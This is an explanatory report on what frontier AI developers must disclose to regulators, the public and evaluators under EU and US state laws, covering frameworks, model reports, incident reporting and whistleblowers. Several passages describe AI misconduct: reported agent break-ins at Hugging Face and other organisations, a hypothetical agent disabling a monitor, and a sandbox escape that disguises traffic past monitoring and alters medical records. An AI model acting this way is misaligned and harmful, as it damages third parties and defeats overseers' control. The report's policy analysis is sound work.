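# What AI developers are asked to reveal to regulators and outside researchers: documents, reports and access to systems

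## What developers are asked to reveal, to whom and why

Frontier developers are the companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws, codes of practice and voluntary agreements call for them to tell outsiders how they manage risk, provide documentation for each model and let some outsiders test the systems themselves. Most of these disclosure and access rules are new. Binding duties began in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and will begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

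### What a customer cannot see

The case for disclosure rules starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. By the time a model goes on sale, its developer has run it at length, with safeguards on and off, and has seen which tests went badly. Customers can only type prompts and read the responses. They can learn this way that the model refuses to help with a nerve agent, but not whether the refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter that somebody might get around. They also can't find out whether the company already uses a stronger model internally.

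*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments nonetheless rely on public information and public products. It says such material usually lacks the exact conditions of a test, any assurance that the result holds outside the test, and any way to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but others have reached it too. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 its finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the documents companies publish with a new model can give little detail about how they got their results.

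Publishing everything would be a poor remedy, because a full account of how a model's safeguards fail would help people break them, and a full account of its training would be useful to rivals. Brundage and colleagues concede that many of the details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. The rules therefore require developers to give different information to different recipients.

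### The terms

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers save the weights during training, and each saved version is called a *checkpoint*. Checkpoints matter because the one an outsider tested may not be the one that went on sale. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it.

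Outsiders can have different levels of access to a model. With *black-box access*, a person sends inputs and sees outputs, as any customer does. *Grey-box access* adds some inner information, such as the probabilities behind each output or the raw chain of thought. *White-box access* lets the person inspect or change the weights and the model's internal computations. Much of what an outsider might want to know is *non-model information*, which can't be learned from the model at any level of access because it is in training logs, code, internal test results and what staff know.

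A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. A *model report* covers one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards; developers often call the public version a *system card*. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models and its internal use of them pose at a given time. An *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety claims. An *audit* is an outside check of claims or practices against a stated standard.

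American state law defines severe risk narrowly. AGORA's text of the California statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words to define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring tools and lost jobs, which probably worry more people.

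### Who is asked to get what

Five audiences have some claim to what a developer knows. The table shows what the laws, codes and agreements together ask developers to give each of them and, where no rule exists, what developers customarily provide.

| Audience | Governance information | Model documentation | System access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The safety framework; in Illinois from 2028, a redacted audit report as well | A model report at release; in California, a summary of the training data | The product, on the same terms as any customer |
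| Regulators | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents | In the EU, technical documentation on request | In the EU, access for the European Commission's own evaluations |
| Businesses that build on the model | Whatever the public gets | In the EU, enough about capabilities and limits to build on the model responsibly | The paid interface, or the weights where the developer releases them |
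| Evaluators | Unpublished documents, records and staff interviews, as far as a contract or an audit law provides | Unpublished test results and methods, on the same footing | Models before release, at a depth that each contract settles |
| Academics | Whatever the public gets | Whatever the public gets | The product, or a research programme that the developer chooses to run |

Most of the disclosures in the two columns on documents are required by statute, while most of the access in the other column is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually let outsiders see non-public material through one-off contracts, and that the public rarely learns the terms. Developers also have considerable control over the timing and scope of the work and over what the outsider may publish.

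### From a research proposal to statute

Researchers worked on access before legislators did. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed *structured access*, in which a developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model through a controlled interface, so that they cannot copy it. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) examined how much such an interface should offer. They classified the kinds of access, checked which ones earlier studies had relied on, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that a lack of access often held research back, but that the access needed differed greatly between research areas. They recommended a "research API", a programming interface made for outside research and evaluation.

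Governments began by relying on developers' promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have outside experts test their systems before release and would report publicly on capabilities and limits, but nobody could enforce these commitments.

The EU imposed enforceable duties through its AI Act, adopted in 2024, and US states followed. California passed a law on training data that year and a broader one on frontier models in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that the draft imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of the act with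 language close to that of California's frontier-model law. Illinois adopted a similar law in July that also requires a yearly audit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. That seems right in practice, since a company that sells a model across the United States would find it hard to keep the model out of all three.

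Events in the summer of 2026 drew wider public attention to the question of outside access. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own agents had likely broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

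Both companies have since said they will work more with outside evaluators. On 29 September their executives and those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices, according to NPR.

### The instruments, tried on one company

*The example developer* is an invented company with yearly revenue of $600 million and one model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication. Lawmakers count operations because computing power is a rough early sign of how capable a model will be. A company can also estimate it before training begins.

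| Instrument | Threshold | Dates | The example developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Covered if it offers the model in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | None of its own; providers choose whether to sign | 2025 | Only if it signs |
| California AB 2013 | None; covers generative AI released since 1 January 2022 and open to Californians | Enacted 28 September 2024; documentation due since 1 January 2026 | Covered if Californians can use the model |
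| California SB 53 | Frontier developer: a model above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Covered, as a large frontier developer |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Covered, as large, if it develops, deploys or operates the model in New York |
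| Illinois SB 315 | The same as SB 53 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Covered, as large |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developer: above 10^26 operations. Large: also, over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Introduced 23 July 2026; a bill, not law | A frontier developer; large only if it spends enough |
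| White House Accord | None; six companies signed | 29 September 2026 | Not a signatory |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the example developer's model exceeds it thirtyfold. Exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest by arguing from the model's actual capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act mainly delayed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The summary on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which refers readers to that amendment, gives the threshold as 10^25.

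The American rules add up the computing power used across a model's stages of training. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards good outputs. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the company a frontier developer even though neither stage exceeded the threshold by itself. In California and New York, a company can qualify even earlier, because the definitions there also cover a company that has begun training and intends to use that much computing power.

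A frontier developer's obligations depend on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of its affiliates, so they can change from year to year. If the example developer's revenue fell to $450 million, then from the next January the states would no longer require a safety framework from it, but it would still have to publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents.

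Davis Wright Tremaine reads the Illinois law as starting with a disclosure filing and whistleblower protection in 2027, with the framework and audit following a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets the 2028 date for the framework and audit, but gives no later date for the report that must accompany a new model. On a literal reading, that report is due from 1 January 2027, even though part of it must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state won't yet require. The example developer can avoid this problem because California already requires it to have a framework.

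The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, measures a developer's size differently, by its revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. At $600 million a year, the example developer's revenue comes to $1.8 billion over three years, well over the $50 million required for a "large" developer but well short of the $5 billion for a "very large" one. It therefore counts as large if it has also spent $1 billion on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI over those three years, or about $333 million a year, whatever the size of its model.

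This choice of measure would put some companies in a higher tier and others in a lower one. For example, a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years is too small for the upper tier of the state laws but would be large under the bill. The reverse would be true of a company with high sales that trained one big model at low cost. The difference could matter a great deal because the bill would also limit what states may do. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" from the states in this field and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban would cover duties already in force. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still in committee.

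All of these thresholds could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. The federal bill would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

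## What to publish and document about a model and its maker

A developer writes its safety framework first, because its report on each model has to describe tests it ran under that framework. It writes the technical documentation and the summaries of training data as the model nears release. These documents overlap, so a company that sells in both Europe and the United States will repeat some facts three or four times for different readers.

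### The safety framework

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. AGORA's copy of the act lists ten matters the framework must cover. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies once a model crosses one, and how it reviews the thresholds and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or staff, and responds to safety incidents, and what internal governance is meant to ensure it does all this. The framework must address the risks of the company using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company takes account of national and international standards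 and when it will revise the framework.

The act leaves the framework's substance to the company and sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the act doesn't specify how many there must be or what they must see. The framework has legal weight because the company must comply with it and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones.

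The example developer might set its threshold for biological weapons at "the model gives significant help to a malicious actor". No test result could show that the model had crossed this threshold, because "significant" is undefined. A better threshold would name the task, the people and the margin, so that an outsider could check it. For instance, the company might commit to stronger safeguards once biology graduates who use the model complete a set planning exercise twice as often as graduates who use only a search engine.

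A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser threshold on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. The act doesn't define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change counts. It must review the framework at least once a year.

New York's act follows California's so closely that the same text should largely work for both. The EU version is more demanding. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers *systemic risk*. This category is wider than catastrophic risk and includes threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For the main systemic risks, the company has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one beyond what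 the model can do now. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model's abilities. California's act permits several tiers but doesn't require measurable ones or a forecast.

Every update to the European framework includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year, the company assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and records any lapses. The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approving it. The public may get much less, because the Code calls for a published summary only "if and insofar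 as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. European officials therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the European public may learn more from the version the company publishes for California.

A company that has no framework yet can borrow the structure of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the European chapter, then on SB 53. That order seems right because a framework that meets the European requirements will cover most of the Californian ones.

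### The model report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives only the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under the framework. A system card that contains all this information satisfies the requirement.

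The duty to publish a report begins when a developer releases the model for third parties to use or build on. Giving an evaluator access doesn't trigger it, and neither does using the model inside the company, even for a year. The developer's framework must still cover internal use of a powerful model, and the developer sends the state periodic summaries of the risk.

The European report, which goes to the AI Office, is much longer. It describes the model's architecture, training and versions, the ways people have used it (including to develop or test other models), and the principles the company intends it to follow. The company must also hand over the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. The company also justifies in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, states the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how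 it decided to go ahead.

It backs the argument with all the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring, any comparison with human performance, and what testers did to bring out the model's full abilities. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Readers can use these samples to tell why a model got its score. For example, a model that scores 20% on a test of hacking skill may lack the skill, may have refused most of the tasks, or may have had its attempts cut short by a software fault.

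Five random samples can easily miss a common fault, though. If a fault spoiled one attempt in ten, a reader of five samples would have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing no spoiled attempts. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, and probably should for any test used to decide whether a model is safe to sell.

The rest of the report covers the safeguards and their limitations, the attackers the company's security is designed to stop, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company attaches reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why it used none. It must also describe discoveries that change the risks for everyone, such as a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites.

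The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. After that, the company updates the report whenever something materially undermines its justification. If a deliberate change would do this, the company updates the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it sends an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The public summary follows the same "if necessary" rule as the framework's and gives only a high-level account of the results and safeguards.

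### Documentation for authorities and business customers

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, not just those above the systemic-risk threshold. Free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirements in Annexes XI and XII. Annex XI lists the information for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the information for businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* combines both lists in one Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses. The annexes divide the information as follows, grouped by subject.

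| Subject | AI Office and national authorities | Businesses that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Date, methods of distribution, licence | The same |
| Use | Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, kinds of system the model can go into | The same |
| The model | Architecture, number of parameters, formats of input and output, main design choices and the reasons for them | Architecture, number of parameters, formats and maximum size of input and output |
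| Integration | Tools, infrastructure and instructions needed to build the model into a system | The same, with relevant software versions and how the model works with outside hardware and software |
| Training data | Type, origin and cleaning; number of data points; how the company obtained and selected them; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Type, origin and cleaning |
| Training process | Methods, techniques and what the training optimises for | Not listed |
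| Resources | Computing power, training time, energy use | Not listed |

The authorities receive this information only on request. The AI Office has to specify the items it wants, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. A national authority has to go through the AI Office, and would usually do so to check a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, that its maker built on somebody else's model.

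Businesses get their part of the documentation without giving a legal basis, and they can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the act. Suppose a recruitment firm uses the example developer's model to build a tool for ranking job applications, and asks whether the model handles Polish as reliably as English. That question would probably qualify. The developer would have 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances, but could still withhold trade secrets.

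The company keeps each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the model poses systemic risk, the company also keeps, for at least ten years, detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations, safeguards and how other software uses the model, and can show the AI Office how it reached its main decisions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the act by means other than signing the Code, and that the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

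### Summaries of the training data

The EU and California both require a separate account of the training data for the public. The AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary on a template from the AI Office. The template's three parts cover general information about the provider, the model and the data; the data sources, divided into public datasets, private and licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data; and how the company handles copyright reservations and illegal content. The company must name the top 10% of internet domains by volume of scraped content. Smaller companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large newspaper can probably learn from this list whether the company used its site, but the owner of a small site outside the top tenth can't.

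California's AB 2013 reaches small developers as well as large ones. The digest that CalMatters reproduces extends the duty to substantial modifications of a system. The act lists twelve items for the developer to post on its website:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a general range will do
4. the types of data points
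5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the company bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the company cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. the period in which it collected them
11. the dates when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

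Half of these questions begin with "whether", so a company can answer several of them with just "yes" or "no". If the answer to the copyright question is "yes", an author still learns nothing about her own book.

### The example developer's list

If the example developer signs the Code and puts its model on sale in the EU, California and New York on Monday 1 March 2027, its paperwork will look like this.

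| Document | Reader | Deadline | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework for the states | The public | Already due in California; in New York from 1 January 2027 | In California, five years for the full text of any redacted passage |
| Safety framework under the Code | AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Approved by 15 February at the latest; with the AI Office within five business days of approval | No separate period |
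| Model report for the states | The public | 1 March | In California, as for the framework |
| Model report under the Code | AI Office; a public summary where necessary | 1 March, or 22 March with an interim report | No separate period |
| Records of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | AI Office, on request | Ready by 1 March | At least until 1 March 2037 |
| Model documentation | Authorities, on request; businesses that build on the model | Ready by 1 March; further answers to businesses within 14 days | Until 1 March 2037 |
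| EU summary of training content | The public | 1 March | No fixed period |
| AB 2013 documentation | The public | 1 March | No fixed period |

The February date is the latest deadline for the framework. The Code also requires the company to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and the act requires that notice once the company knows the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. The framework may therefore be due months before anything else on the list.

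The company must also review the list whenever the model changes. If it retrains the model in June to handle video, it will probably need a new report for the states, a revised report for the AI Office before the new version goes on sale, and new entries in both summaries of training data. Even smaller changes could require an update for the AI Office by 1 September, six months after release.

### What companies leave out

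*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly series from Stanford, is the fullest comparison of what companies publish. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond and correct their disclosures.

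The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The big American laboratories scored in the middle, which Wan and colleagues attribute to their wanting to avoid embarrassment but having little incentive to do better.

The average for 2024 was 58, but it is hard to establish from these numbers that transparency declined, as the paper claims, because both the indicators and the mix of companies changed. The low level of the 2025 scores is better established than the size of the drop. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine had stayed the same, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the others harder to satisfy. Mistral, which fell by 37 points, submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, for example, published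 its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The worst gap is in training data. Companies averaged 15% on disclosing its size, composition and availability, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) prepared the *Anthropic Transparency Report* for the index. It shows that Anthropic had published the general kinds of data behind its Claude 4 models, including public web pages, licensed material, and conversations from users who had opted in, along with its web crawler's name and instructions for blocking it. But for 11 of the first 18 questions, all about data, the reply is that the information is proprietary. Anthropic described its data processing as "several" methods "including" two that it named, but the scorers gave no point because a reader couldn't tell what the other methods were.

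Some of the same information is now required by law. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose at least a range for the number of data points. Anthropic declined to give the index this figure in any form. xAI has challenged the law in court.

Companies score better on thresholds in the index, though the test is easy to pass. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed some level of risk at which they would hold back a model or add safeguards. A useless threshold is harder to spot than a missing one because the reader has to ask what test result would trigger it, and the index doesn't grade thresholds that way.

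Late reporting shows up as a gap between two indicators. Twelve companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues explain the gap by noting that good capability scores help sell the product, while bad risk results could help someone sue. The risk indicator doesn't distinguish a company that published weeks late from one that never published, so lateness may account for only part of the gap. SB 53 has since made it unlawful for a large frontier developer to publish these results late or not at all.

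A second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether companies had kept the eight commitments introduced in 2023, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

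A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some of the high scores are equally weak evidence. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because those that made neither got full marks. Two scorers working separately agreed only 76% of the time, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that would involve.

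The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this area, which is consistent with the scores it reports, but its results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right. There were three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. The paper also reports that no company earned all three points, so the other five could have earned at most ten points, or 20.8%.

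### Whether published frameworks change anything

One can argue that published frameworks change very little, because the large companies were already writing them. California's legislature itself describes published frameworks as an established industry practice in SB 53's findings. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with passages from documents that leading companies had already published. Where such a passage exists, a company that signs the Code is promising what it already claims to do. The company also sets its own thresholds and can change them. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking major action while it changes nothing.

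The legal status of these documents has changed, even where their wording has not. In 2023 a company that ignored its own framework risked criticism, but a large frontier developer that does so in California now breaks the law and faces civil penalties. Under the Code, a regulator also sees the unredacted text and can ask for the evidence. Publication also lets people compare one year's framework with the next and notice if a company has weakened a threshold.

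There is evidence that outside scrutiny changes what companies publish. During the scoring of the Stanford index, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with prompting new disclosures about the security of model weights, an indicator that eight of the 13 companies in their study met. Neither study measured whether scrutiny also changes how companies build or test models, which is much harder to determine.

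Neither study can show what effect the new laws have. Both finished before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The index found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than the rest, but the models it scored predate the Code, so signing can't explain much of the difference. The sceptics seem right that a vague framework will change little, because nobody can show that a company has broken it. A precise one at least gives enforcers specific commitments to check. From 2028, yearly auditors in Illinois will check companies against their own frameworks, and a company that has promised only to take "appropriate" measures will pass easily.

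## Reporting to regulators and answering their demands

Safety frameworks and model reports describe what a developer expects of its model. Regulators also need to know when something goes wrong. A developer must report some of these events without being asked and supply other information only when a regulator demands it. American law requires little of either. Its definition of a reportable event leaves out most break-ins by AI agents, and California's frontier-model law gives the office that receives the reports no power to demand more information.

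### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report a *critical safety incident*, which means any of four things:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
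- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. If a foreign intelligence service stole the example developer's weights, the company wouldn't have to tell California until the theft led to an injury. It also wouldn't have to report an agent that escaped its controls and emptied a stranger's bank account. Taking the money would count as a catastrophe only if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

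New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies the four definitions almost word for word but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours also start earlier, once a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't sure.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase repeated in its *Recital 115*. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. The incidents they must report include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured.

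| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
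| Reportable events | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
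| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | An amended report, if the company wishes | The same | An update at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The reports also differ in depth. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An official reading it could learn that an agent escaped, but probably not how. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code requires a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause.

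*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says the European Commission does not consider reporting an incident to be an admission of wrongdoing, but that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. According to the firm, the Commission wants companies to keep records before anything happens because the early signs of an incident are often scattered across systems, and a company may have overwritten them by the time it notices the incident.

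Members of the public can also report incidents to the California and New York offices, so the victim of a break-in could file a report even if the developer didn't. The offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The American penalties apply only to large developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but neither act sets a penalty if they don't.

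In both states, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow those rules instead. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### What a company files when nothing has gone wrong

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They don't have to publish a report on a model they use only in-house, though it may write the company's code or help train the next model for months before customers can use it.

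The summaries are due every three months, unless the company specifies another "reasonable schedule" in writing. New York's office must agree to the alternative schedule, but California doesn't have to approve it. Both states keep the summaries out of public records.

The duty covers summaries of "any assessment" but doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, so a vague framework can lead to a vague summary. It also covers only catastrophic risk. If the example developer's coding agent switched off a monitoring tool in May, and the company concluded that this could never have contributed to a catastrophe, the company could leave the episode out of its June summary. Neither act defines internal use, so a company might also argue that testing a model is different from using it.

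New York also requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's business names, addresses and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement contains no information about risk, but it gives officials someone to call if there is an incident.

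### Employees who report danger

Staff may know about a danger that their employer hasn't reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a *covered employee* who reports a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

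If an employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to dismiss or punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a high standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

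Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can make reports anonymously. The company gives an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation, and shares the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

The main weakness is that a "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that late changes to the bill excluded most people who work at AI companies. A salesperson who heard that the company had ignored a bad test result wouldn't qualify, and an engineer who trained the model might not either. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of the act, but it may not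 if they report a danger that doesn't involve breaking a law.

The newspaper also objects that the act protects reports about only four types of incident, three of which require that someone has already been killed or injured. The final text is broader, because it uses the four types to help determine which employees it covers and lets those employees report a danger before any such incident happens. The act does not list the press among the recipients of protected reports.

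### A break-in, day by day

Suppose the example developer has signed the Code and releases its model on 1 March 2027 as planned. In April it tests the model's hacking skills on dummy targets in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. An agent running on the model escapes the sandbox and breaks into a Dutch company that stores medication records for clinics. The agent copies thousands of records and overwrites a few.

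| Date in 2027 | What the developer learns | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | Nothing; the break-in happens unnoticed | No clock | No clock | No clock |
| Friday 9 April | The model broke into the Dutch company | Not reportable | Not reportable | Five-day clock starts |
| Monday 12 April | The agent disguised its traffic to get past the monitor | Perhaps reportable, by 27 April | Perhaps reportable, by 15 April | Clock still running |
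| Wednesday 14 April | Nothing new | No change | No change | First report due |
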